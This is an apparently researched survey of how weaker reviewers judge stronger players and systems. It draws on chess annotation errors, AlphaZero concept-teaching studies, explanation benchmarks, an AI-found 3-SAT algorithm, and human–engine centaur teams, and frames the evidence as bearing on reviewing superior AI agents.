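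A second case is closer to reviewing a stronger player. Kasparov beat Robert Hübner in a match game in 1985, and the magazine *CHESS* criticised Hübner's 14th move, a queen retreat. It had apparently relied on Raymond Keene, who had called the retreat inexplicable in *The Spectator* and asked why Hübner hadn't pushed a pawn instead. Kasparov then published his own notes, which rejected the pawn move, praised the queen retreat as "an excellent positional idea" and named Hübner's 27th and 30th moves as the fatal errors. Neither magazine had commented on either of those moves. The judge here is the winning player rather than an engine, but Kasparov was much stronger than the writers and gave a short variation showing why the pawn move failed.

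The case also shows why agreement among annotators can mislead. *CHESS* seems to have taken its criticism from Keene, and Winter complains that writers often copy a champion's published analysis without saying so. When a move is "generally condemned", as Karpov's queen move was, some of those condemning it may never have analysed it.

A reader can sometimes detect annotating by result without an engine. Winter criticises Reuben Fine's book on the 1972 world championship match, in which Fine called a string of Boris Spassky's moves bad in two games, yet said he missed a draw many moves later. If a draw was still available, the earlier moves might have made Spassky's task harder, but they can't each have been decisive under perfect play unless his opponent kept making mistakes that restored the draw.

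Kingston, in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements for My Best Games of Chess 1908-1937*, names eight games, out of a collection of more than 200, in which Alekhine's notes present a win as the result of a master plan when the opponent had simply made a mistake at a crucial moment. This gives only a rough idea of how common the habit is, since Kingston lists the games as examples and there may be more. He suggests that Alekhine wrote some of these notes this way because, before 1927, he was looking for backers for a world championship challenge and had reason to appear omniscient.

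Kingston noticed another pattern, which a desire for money doesn't explain. When Alekhine was attacking, he tended to overlook ways for the opponent to save a draw, especially by perpetual check. He did this mostly in games after 1927, when he already held the title.

Modern grandmasters can make the same kind of error. For *Grandmaster Vs. Game Review*, Anthony Levin asked the grandmaster Rafael Leitao to annotate a 1946 game he had never seen, without an engine or an opening book. White won the game with a famous queen sacrifice. Levin then compared Leitao's notes with the output of Game Review, Chess.com's engine-based analysis tool. In several places, Leitao had approved natural attacking moves or had not commented on them, but the tool found that Black could have taken the advantage. After the sacrifice, Black still had one way to save the game. Leitao found the right first move and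 followed the most dangerous line for several more, but he missed a queen move that guarded against mate, held up White's pawn and threatened endless checks, and he concluded that Black had little hope.

Leitao knew that White had won, so the result may have influenced him. But the attack also looked overwhelming, and a grandmaster shown the position without the result might have made the same mistake. Winter and Kingston chose their examples for being striking, which similarly weakens them as evidence. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. To measure it in chess, a researcher could give annotators the same first forty moves with different endings and compare their marks. An annotator who only makes mistakes of calculation would give the same marks whatever the ending.

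Whether reviewers favour the winner matters when they review a superior agent, because such an agent nearly always wins. If they do, they will consistently overrate the agent's moves, including the occasional bad one, and these errors will not cancel out over many games.

### Moves that people call brilliant

Annotators don't simply reward the moves that gain the most. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games from the 624 most popular Lichess "studies", which are annotated collections that users make and share. Users had given two exclamation marks to 820 moves. Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained classifiers to distinguish these moves from others that users had marked as good or had annotated without calling them bad.

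The researchers described each move using the output of two programs, the superhuman engine Leela and the human-like Maia, at a rating of about 1900. Each program examined the position five times, looking at between 10 and 100,000 positions. The researchers recorded the estimated winning chances before and after the move, whether the program had found the move, and the shape of the tree of continuations it had searched, which differs between a position with many ways to win and one with a single long path to victory.

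| What the classifier used | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Leela's winning chances before and after the move | 61% |
| Whether the move was the programs' first choice, at each search size | 64% |
| Both programs' winning chances at each search size | 68% |
| All features, simple model | 74% |
| All features, best neural network | 79% |

A classifier given only the winning chances did little better than guessing, partly because most of the other moves were decent too. The more useful result is that it improved when it could track how the evaluation changed as the search grew. Brilliant moves tended to look poor after a brief search and very good after a long one. Maia's estimates for these moves were especially low early on and stayed well below Leela's even after longer searches.

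Zaidi and Guerzhoy also set Maia's evaluation after each move to the lowest possible value and changed nothing else. The classifier's brilliance score rose by an average of about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is statistically clear but small. It fits the idea that people call a move brilliant partly because a player of ordinary strength would have rejected it.

To mark such a move correctly, the annotator has to know that it works. The Lichess users could have learned this from the result of the game, a book or an engine, and the study doesn't separate these. A reviewer with only first impressions might rate the move as poorly as Maia does after a brief search, and mark it as a blunder. Marks for brilliance also leave out essential but easy moves, such as recapturing a queen. Zaidi and Guerzhoy add that their annotators were anonymous and that experts might have different tastes.

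### Disagreements with the engine's verdict

Other studies have directly recorded people disagreeing with an engine's verdict, though usually while measuring something else. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that comments on moves. The engine Leela rated each move and identified better ones, and a language model put this into words. Crowdworkers compared the system's comments with those of other systems and preferred them to an earlier system's at least 72 percent of the time.

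But the crowdworkers sometimes disputed accurate comments, which Lee and colleagues take to mean that the workers disagreed with Leela. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the workers may not have been strong players. To qualify, each had to pick the checkmating move from three options in two positions, and someone guessing at random would pass one time in nine. Still, this is one of the few cases here in which weaker players judged a much stronger player's opinions. Lee and colleagues conclude that human judgement may not be a good enough standard for evaluating superhuman systems.

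Better players also disagree with one another when they have an engine to help them. In a study of machine-written commentary, Hebbar and colleagues asked four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 to judge whether 50 claims about chess positions were correct. The players could see the board and an engine's analysis. Each pair agreed on 73 to 91 percent of the claims. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four together scored 0.285. Hebbar and colleagues warn that this score is sensitive to the mix of claims, 70 percent of which their automatic judge had marked as incorrect. The players were checking individual statements, which should be easier than finding the move that decided a whole game.

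Some disagreement is about which moves deserve a comment. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained language models to narrate whole games, using 1,900 games from a popular YouTube commentator. One version, which received the engine's output only as text, gave long explanations whenever the score moved, even by 0.1 to 0.3 pawns. The researchers write that human commentators ignore such small changes because the character of the position hasn't changed. The model also passed over sacrifices and quiet winning moves, which interest people but hardly change the score. These are the researchers' impressions of the models' output, and they did not count what human commentators do.

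Ignoring such small changes is usually sensible. From a level position, losing 0.3 pawns lowers a player's winning chances by less than 3 percentage points on the Lichess curve, and the engine's score can change by 0.3 pawns just because it searches longer. But when a player loses through many small concessions, a commentator who skips every small change will miss the whole explanation. A very strong engine might well beat humans this way.

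No published study seems to directly compare annotators' marks with engine evaluations over thousands of moves. Such a comparison would be the most useful evidence. It would show how often a question mark falls on a move that lost substantial winning chances, and how many such moves get no mark. Percentage agreement would be a poor measure, because most moves in most games are sound. In Hebbar and colleagues' test of whether commentary could identify bad moves, 224 of the 265 moves were good, so a commentator who never criticised anything would have been right 84.5 percent of the time.

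### How far the evidence carries over to stronger agents

Nearly all these games were between people, so when Alekhine or Kasparov looked for the losing move, he was looking for a human mistake of a kind he might have made himself. The annotators were also about as strong as the players, and often had played the games themselves. A club player reviewing an engine's game has neither advantage, and would probably make at least as many annotation errors as the champions did.

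The games checked may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, because annotators write about games that are beautiful, important or puzzling. Fishbein, for example, suggested the Korchnoi game as a puzzle after finding its published analysis unconvincing. In ordinary games the decisive mistake may be a dropped piece that anyone can find. This selection is less of a problem for Kingston's check of New York 1924, which covered every game of the tournament.

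*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) found that Stockfish's evaluation stays close to zero through the opening in human games, while in games between engines one side's advantage grows quickly from the first moves. Engine tournaments often start from deliberately unbalanced positions, which may explain part of the difference. Engine games are also longer on average. An annotator used to human games, where the balance often lasts until someone errs, may start looking for the decisive moves too late in an engine game.

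Annotators can reasonably say that most of them were not trying to find the largest error. Kingston notes that Alekhine devoted much of his New York book to instructive points of position and strategy, which an engine of the time could hardly assess. In 1946, a writer in the magazine *Chess World*, quoted by Winter, objected to notes that only sort moves into correct and inferior, and thought an annotator should "enter into the mind of the player". Levin similarly thought that Leitao explained the game better than the computer, despite missing tactics that it found.

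An engine's score is also a poor guide to what is worth teaching. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, Barthelemy found that about 64 percent of positions were within one pawn of equal. Some of these would have been easy to play and others extremely hard, like the one Black would have faced after the king move that Karpov missed. A teacher has good reason to spend time on the hard positions even if the score doesn't change.

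This defence justifies leaving things out and choosing a small instructive mistake over a large dull one, but not recommending a move that allows checkmate or naming the wrong move as fatal. The wish to teach can also cause errors. Macon Shibut, in a book about the nineteenth-century champion Paul Morphy, argued that annotators who want to educate or entertain need the hero's win to look like a matter of course, and that they had reduced Morphy's games to "a collection of fables". Cecil Purdy, an Australian annotator, complained that writers give students the wrong impression by condemning very slight errors.

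Annotators may not even understand the player's reasoning. The grandmaster John Nunn recalled reading other people's notes on his early games and sometimes hardly believing that they were about the same game. When he began to annotate, he found it hard to follow another player's reasoning. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, disliked annotating other people's games for the same reason. Nunn could at least compare the notes with what he remembered thinking. When the player is an engine, its moves and scores can show that an annotator's variation is wrong, but not whether the annotator has explained the move correctly.

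## What experts learn from play beyond their own level

An annotator can use an engine to find out that a move was right without learning anything useful for the next game. A reviewer who studied enough superior play might learn to see what the stronger player sees, and would then need the engine less. Endgames that computers have solved completely are the cleanest test of this, because the correct moves are known.

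### A specialist against a perfect database

John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, took such a test in the 1980s, on the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Since 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up near the corner, most players had believed that the knight could hold a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson's computer analysis of every position showed that the bishops nearly always win, although this can take 66 moves.

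Roycroft studied the ending and then played ten won positions against a database that defended perfectly. He won eight games and abandoned two. Optimal play needed 38 percent as many moves as he took. At that rate, he would take about 130 moves to win a position that can be won in 50.

Once a perfect defender reaches a drawn position, it never loses, so in the eight games he won, Roycroft cannot have made any move that turned the win into a draw. He could keep a winning position winning, but he was much worse at telling which moves made progress. A reviewer with this kind of knowledge could correctly approve a hundred of an agent's moves in a row and still not know which ones mattered.

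Roycroft also divided optimal play into five phases. The fourth was long, and its purpose remained unclear. The database could confirm that each move in it was the quickest route to the win, but it contained no reasons for the moves. Dividing play into phases uses the first of the four abilities, noticing where something changes, and the fourth phase shows that a person can do this without being able to explain the moves.

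Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko later tried to extract usable concepts from a tablebase. They chose king, bishop and knight against a lone king, an ending that can be won in at most 33 moves but that many club players find difficult. Their method combined a search program with machine learning in which an expert explains particular examples and the program builds rules around those explanations. It produced goals and instructions that a teacher could use. But textbooks already contained a method for winning this ending, so the expert knew roughly what a good explanation would look like. An expert would have had to understand Roycroft's fourth phase before this method could help with it.

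The grandmaster Matthew Sadler does something similar by hand for whole games. In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, he described running many engine games from one position under different conditions, then using the results to work out what the position requires, such as one side exchanging queens. He found that engines bring out the "key points of a position but never the actual key point itself". A commercial program that puts engine output into words gave him one very good insight mixed with about fifty irrelevant ones, and it still took a grandmaster to pick out the good one.

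### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores a tree of continuations and prefers one line to the others. At each position in a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, and looked for one that separated the preferred line (+) from a worse line (−) at every depth t up to T:

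minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, so minimizing it pushes most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids. This lets the method detect prophylaxis, which means preventing an opponent's plan, because the prevented plan still appears in the search tree.

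To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** An early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20 percent of the time had to improve on new positions after training on examples of the concept. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
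- **Novelty.** The concept had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate ideas were kept. Many of the others were familiar or applied to only one position, so this doesn't mean that people could never learn 98 percent of what AlphaZero knows. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that another program had already learned, while Roycroft had to deal with everything in the ending.

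All four grandmasters held or had held a world title. The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but Schut and colleagues kept the individual scores anonymous. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best continuation in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which one a puzzle illustrated.

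| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still about 2.7 times that, so it probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published error implies.

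It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen or more solutions that looked unnatural, a player might simply start choosing unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for unusual ideas. They tested for a similar effect when they trained the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparable control for the grandmasters.

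One puzzle shows how easy a decisive step can be to miss. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3, taking two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one. But the pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can soon give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A reviewer would naturally pick the queen sacrifice as the decisive step, although it worked only because of the bishop move to g5 four moves earlier.

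The test measured whether grandmasters could find AlphaZero's move, which is harder than a reviewer's usual task of judging a given move. When the grandmasters saw the solutions, they praised them, and one called an idea very nice but hard to spot, but they knew the solutions came from AlphaZero. A better test of reviewing would show them AlphaZero's move beside a plausible inferior one, without saying which was which.

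The study also leaves explanation mostly untested. Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the example positions for one concept had in common, and warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concept. The grandmasters may have learned from examples without any verbal explanation. That could be enough to play better moves, but a developer would find it hard to turn into written instructions for other reviewers.

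### Testing an explanation on nearby positions

An explanation can fit every example someone has seen and still be wrong. Press and Golubev (2026) built a test for this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They ask what becomes true after an engine's preferred move but not after a weaker one. The answer has to be a motif, a feature that is either present or absent in a position, written as a short computer program so that its meaning is unambiguous.

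The test uses 100 positions from games between strong players. In each, the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative loses much or all of it. Stockfish plays on from both moves to produce two sets of later positions. A language model is given four positions from each set and proposes motifs, and the researchers test whether these motifs can be used to sort positions the model has not seen. The unseen positions include a third set, the "nearby negatives". To make one, the researchers follow the good line for a while and then have the player who is ahead make a weaker move that gives up the advantage.

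The nearby negatives rule out explanations that only describe incidental features of a position. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones. But the pawn was still on d6 after Black went wrong later in the good line, so it can't have been the reason for the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three sets, so a motif that fails on every nearby negative scores zero.

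Language models did badly when asked directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent, and the best of eight models scored 17.3 percent. Many of their motifs only named the squares that certain pieces stood on. Press and Golubev then had each model build a stock of general motifs before explaining anything. The model proposed motifs, and a program counted how often each was true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" was true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. The method kept motifs whose rates in the two groups differed by more than one percentage point, unless they overlapped too much with a better one. To explain a move, it picked the motifs that best combined general usefulness with fit to the positions at hand.

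With this method all eight models improved, and Fable 5 scored highest at 29.6 percent, but most explanations still failed on many unseen positions. Using the answers to choose the best motif for each position from all the models' selections would have raised the score to 66 percent. The models had often found a decent explanation but failed to recognise it. Sadler similarly had to find a program's one good insight among fifty others.

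Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare pairs of explanations. The players preferred the new method's explanation in 59.9 percent of 232 responses, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The preference for higher-scoring explanations was clearer on questions where most players agreed. On this evidence, how convincing a strong player finds an explanation is a weak guide to whether it would hold in a slightly different position.

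The study did not ask the players to propose motifs or sort positions, so it has no human score to compare with the models'. The test would suit human reviewers well. An annotator who says that a move won because it weakened the king could look at five similar positions and say in which of them the advantage remains. But passing would show only that the annotator had found a useful regularity. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

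### Strange moves and good moves

In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match of Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Press and Golubev recount that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Schut and colleagues still use the move as their main example of knowledge that a machine had and people did not.

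The one in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was and gives almost no information about how good it was. With 36 stones played, more than 300 points were still empty. If 300 of the possible moves each had a one in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice, together they would account for only 3 percent of human choices in that position, and nearly all of them would be bad. An expert can notice a strange move by comparing it with thousands of remembered games, but has to see where it leads to know that it is good.

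The commentators also knew that AlphaGo had played the move. Given AlphaGo's strength, a strange move was much more likely to be good than the same move by an amateur, so trusting it was reasonable. But this is a judgement about the player, and it fails in the cases where a reviewer is most needed. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the match after playing several strange-looking moves that were mistakes. A reviewer who approved every surprising move because a stronger player made it would have approved those too.

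Marking move 37 as worth a closer look would still have been useful, and it would have been correct whether the move was good or bad. Reviewers do harm when they record their surprise as a judgement of the move's quality, since brilliant moves tend to look poor at first, as Zaidi and Guerzhoy found.

### A proof that outsiders could simplify

The difference between finding out that something is right and understanding why is sharper in mathematics than in games. Imagine n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time any method needs must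 grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n/√log n), where O allows for a constant factor, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. OpenAI checked its result in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

The people best placed to understand the result could not read it at first. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding, checking and releasing it, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the group wrote a clearer one before publication. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) remarked that the field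 was still struggling to understand earlier AI results.

Even so, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Nobody had found such an algorithm in 27 years, so this is good evidence that recognising an idea is easier than finding it. Whether they had found the decisive idea depends on what "decisive" means. A simpler proof shows that whatever it leaves out was unnecessary. It doesn't show that the remaining idea is the only one that would have worked, or which step in the AI's search led to the discovery. Unlike a chess annotator, who reviews the play itself, the researchers were reviewing the finished product.

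Later work is stronger evidence that outsiders had found the part that mattered. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) restates the core of that algorithm as a recursion, a procedure that applies itself at successive levels. Each level squares the number of nodes the procedure handles and reduces part of the exponent by a constant factor. Because repeated squaring grows so quickly, there is room for only about log log n levels, so the total saving is small. A factor of √2 at each level, for example, would give a total factor of √log n. If the tables store different information, the same recursion counts how many settings satisfy exactly j rules, for every j. This refutes a second hypothesis, a result neither original paper had stated.

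Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, likewise drew a stronger consequence from the proofs and showed how future improvements to certain algorithms of this kind would extend to a much wider class of computations. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, worked out which weaker hypothesis could replace the old one in hundreds of results that relied on it. Someone who can change part of an argument and correctly predict the effect has understood that part. This is close to the test that Press and Golubev set for chess explanations.

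Because the proofs could be checked, these researchers did not have to be as good as the AI to know that it was right. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that another OpenAI proof was correct because of its reported Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it, even though it built on Yuen's own work from 2016. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in their research blog *Computational Complexity*, also took the 3-SAT proofs as correct and went on to discuss related conjectures. A club player can trust a stronger engine's move too, but has no short proof that the move is right, only an evaluation that a longer search might change.

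Second, a proof is made of separate claims, so a reader can remove one and run the checker on the rest. If the shorter proof passes, the removed claim was unnecessary, and even a weak mathematician can find this out. A chess reviewer who takes back the bishop move to g5 has to find someone strong enough to play on. Roycroft's database could play on perfectly, but it had no intermediate claims to remove and test. It gave the right move in each position but nothing that connected one position with the next, whereas even an unreadable proof contains the reasons somewhere.

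Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement, so a person still has to read the statement and confirm that it means what its authors intended. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which the paper did not mention. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the new method is no faster than trying every possibility on any input that a computer could store.

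Understanding the proof will take far longer than checking it did. Williams's group plans to produce a version that people can read in full, hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026, and meet in person in 2027.

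## Human and engine teams and the choice of when to intervene

A chess reviewer has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to settle whether a move was right, but usually has an engine that is right nearly all the time. The reviewer can add something only by recognising the positions where the engine's judgement needs checking. Human and engine teams, known as centaurs, depend on the same skill. The team plays exactly like the engine if the person never overrules it, and worse if the person overrules it at the wrong moments.

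### The freestyle tournaments

From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments on an internet chess server. Entrants could consult any program, database or person, and usually had an hour each per game plus 15 seconds a move. They could also let an engine play by itself until the seventh tournament, when the organisers began requiring moves to be entered by hand.

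Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton, won the first tournament as ZackS. Their US ratings were 1381 and 1685, and they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final. Hydra, the program that decisively beat Michael Adams that same year, had two entries running on special hardware, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both went out early. Another engine playing alone got further, but according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker machine completely outclassed it.

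The winners explained their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines, and when one of them found something strong, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They said one of their main strengths was knowing how each engine evaluates certain types of position. At move 23 of a game against Dobrov, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The team moved the queen instead, because Black would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his central pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later and won the game, but the win doesn't show that the engines were wrong.

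Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player rated 2163, won the fifth tournament in 2007 without human partners. In *Freestyle Chess* (2007), a report by the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, Nielsen explains the choice to use only one engine, Rybka. A centaur has to know which lines the engine tends to neglect and which positions it misjudges, and Nielsen doubted that a second engine would add much to a player who knew this.

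One of Nielsen's qualifying games shows how this worked. The position looked like a clear draw, but Nielsen knew that Rybka and most other engines misevaluated pawn endings that were still many moves away. If the pieces were traded, White would have two pawns against one on one side of the board, which was enough to make Nielsen search for hidden possibilities. He found a win based on a surprising rook check. The opponent could still have forced the draw but went wrong two moves later, and the check decided the game. None of the engines Nielsen tried rated the check as strong within a reasonable time.

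Nielsen, a club player, used knowledge of the engines' habits to find a critical moment that they missed. Nielsen only had to remember one kind of position in which Rybka was unreliable and spend time on those positions, not be better than Rybka at chess in general. A reviewer of a software agent could do the same if someone had compiled a list of the agent's typical mistakes.

In *Freestyle*, a review of the first seven tournaments, Nickel (2008) reports that players who always thought they knew better than the computer lost. Those who trusted it blindly often lost too when they met a strong centaur, unless they had overpowering hardware, a good opening book and some luck.

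### What else could explain the wins

The tournaments are weak evidence that centaurs could tell when to trust the engine, because the winners had several other advantages. By Nickel's count, the first seven champions all had strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines. Five were teams, and only three included an international master or grandmaster.

Using several engines may help by itself. If two engines prefer different moves, even someone who knows nothing about chess can see that the position deserves more time. Nielsen got a similar warning by running the same engine on two computers. A fast borrowed computer looked for the best move, while the other listed the two to four best moves, which showed how many alternatives were worth checking. Both methods are good ways to locate critical moments, but the person mainly contributes a sensible procedure.

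Much of the work also happened before the games. Nielsen had studied one opening, the Najdorf, for months before the 2007 final, and all the wins needed for first prize came from it. In the first round Nielsen beat the Italian team Rodo in 37 moves, after giving up a rook for a bishop at move 26. The opponents wondered whether this was a mouse slip, and Nielsen thought no engine would find or like the move. Nielsen had worked it out at home, and the preparation lasted until move 34. The win therefore doesn't show that Nielsen could spot a critical moment with an hour on the clock.

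Computing power also mattered. ChessBase told prospective entrants that the power of their computers mattered more than how many they had. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that an engine playing alone on 32 processors came first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth tournament. About half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone. On those figures, having a person involved made no difference to the chance of qualifying, although the engines playing alone may have had better hardware.

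People did better in the finals. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a team led by Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won the final that followed, while the 32-processor engine came only sixth. A year earlier, three engines playing alone had reached the tie-breaks of the third tournament and lost there, according to ChessBase's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*. Longer time limits may have helped in 2006 by giving people more time to analyse. Players in the finals also knew whom they would face and could prepare for a particular engine's opening book.

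There were few decisive games to learn from. In the fifth final, 67 percent of games ended in draws, and among the top eight teams only 5 of 28 games had a winner. Another win in that final came from a mouse slip.

Isolating the person's contribution would require entering the same engine on the same hardware many times, with and without a human partner, and nobody did this. The best related evidence is a 2022 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which compared people's results in ordinary chess tournaments with their results as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the study found no correspondence between the two. Good centaurs apparently had some skill other than ordinary playing strength, but that skill could have been configuring computers as easily as sensing critical moments.

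Engines have also improved greatly since then. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur third. Even if the humans in the 2007 centaur teams knew when to overrule Rybka, they might find nothing worth overruling in a current engine.

### Choosing between two programs

Shoresh and Loewenstein built a simplified centaur out of programs to isolate and measure the skill of choosing which team member to trust. One member was Maia, which imitates human players, at a rating of 1900. The other was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Both played without searching ahead, and the researchers first picked a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

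The team played against Stockfish, limited to a very shallow search. On each turn, Maia and Leela each proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played that move. If they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two proposals and could not play anything else. The researchers tried three kinds of manager:

- **The expert** was a newer version of Stockfish, which scored both proposals and picked the one it rated higher.
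- **The trained manager** was a neural network that saw the position but not the proposed moves, and had to decide whether to trust Maia or Leela there. To train it, the researchers played games to the end from both proposals at each disagreement, with the current version of the manager making the later choices, and used the results to train the next version.
- **The approximate oracle** played out each proposal against an exact copy of the opponent, with the better team member making all the team's later moves. It then went back and chose the proposal that had led to the better result.

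Each version of the team played 1,000 games, from 500 opening positions with both colours. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert, searching one half-move ahead | 0.48 |
| Expert, best result at any search depth | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two styles did not help by itself. Every real manager did better than either program alone, which is evidence that two players of similar strength have different weaknesses and that someone can learn to exploit the difference.

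### Why a stronger expert hardly helped

At its deepest setting, the expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone. Yet letting it search up to 15 half-moves ahead instead of one improved the team's score by only about 0.02. A difference that small between two sets of 1,000 games could easily be luck.

The oracle chose from the same two moves as the expert and did far better, so the limited choice doesn't explain the expert's handicap. Shoresh and Loewenstein blame the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others know. The expert scored each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would. It therefore sometimes chose a strong move that needed a follow-up neither of them would find. A deeper search makes the expert's judgement more accurate for games it would finish itself, but Maia and Leela finish these games.

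The trained manager learned from games that the team itself finished, so its training took the team's weaknesses into account. The researchers found that the network gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's proposed moves, so it apparently did not judge the moves themselves. It did give more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that choosing whom to trust requires some knowledge of the subject, but no more than the team members have.

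That is encouraging for a weaker reviewer, but the trained manager learned from something reviewers rarely have, the outcomes of many disagreements between the same two players against the same opponent. A person reviewing a software agent would need a similar record of their disagreements with the agent and who turned out to be right.

The researchers also could not turn the manager's knowledge into a simple rule. They measured 15 features that a chess player would understand, such as the number of pawns and pieces left and how many squares the king could reach. No single feature differed much between the positions where the manager chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. A simple weighted sum of the features always chose the same program. A large neural network using the same features worked, with a score of 0.47, but a person could not easily learn its rule. The experiment found no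 division between Maia and Leela as simple as the one Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko described in 1982, when they said that computers were better at tactics and people at positional play.

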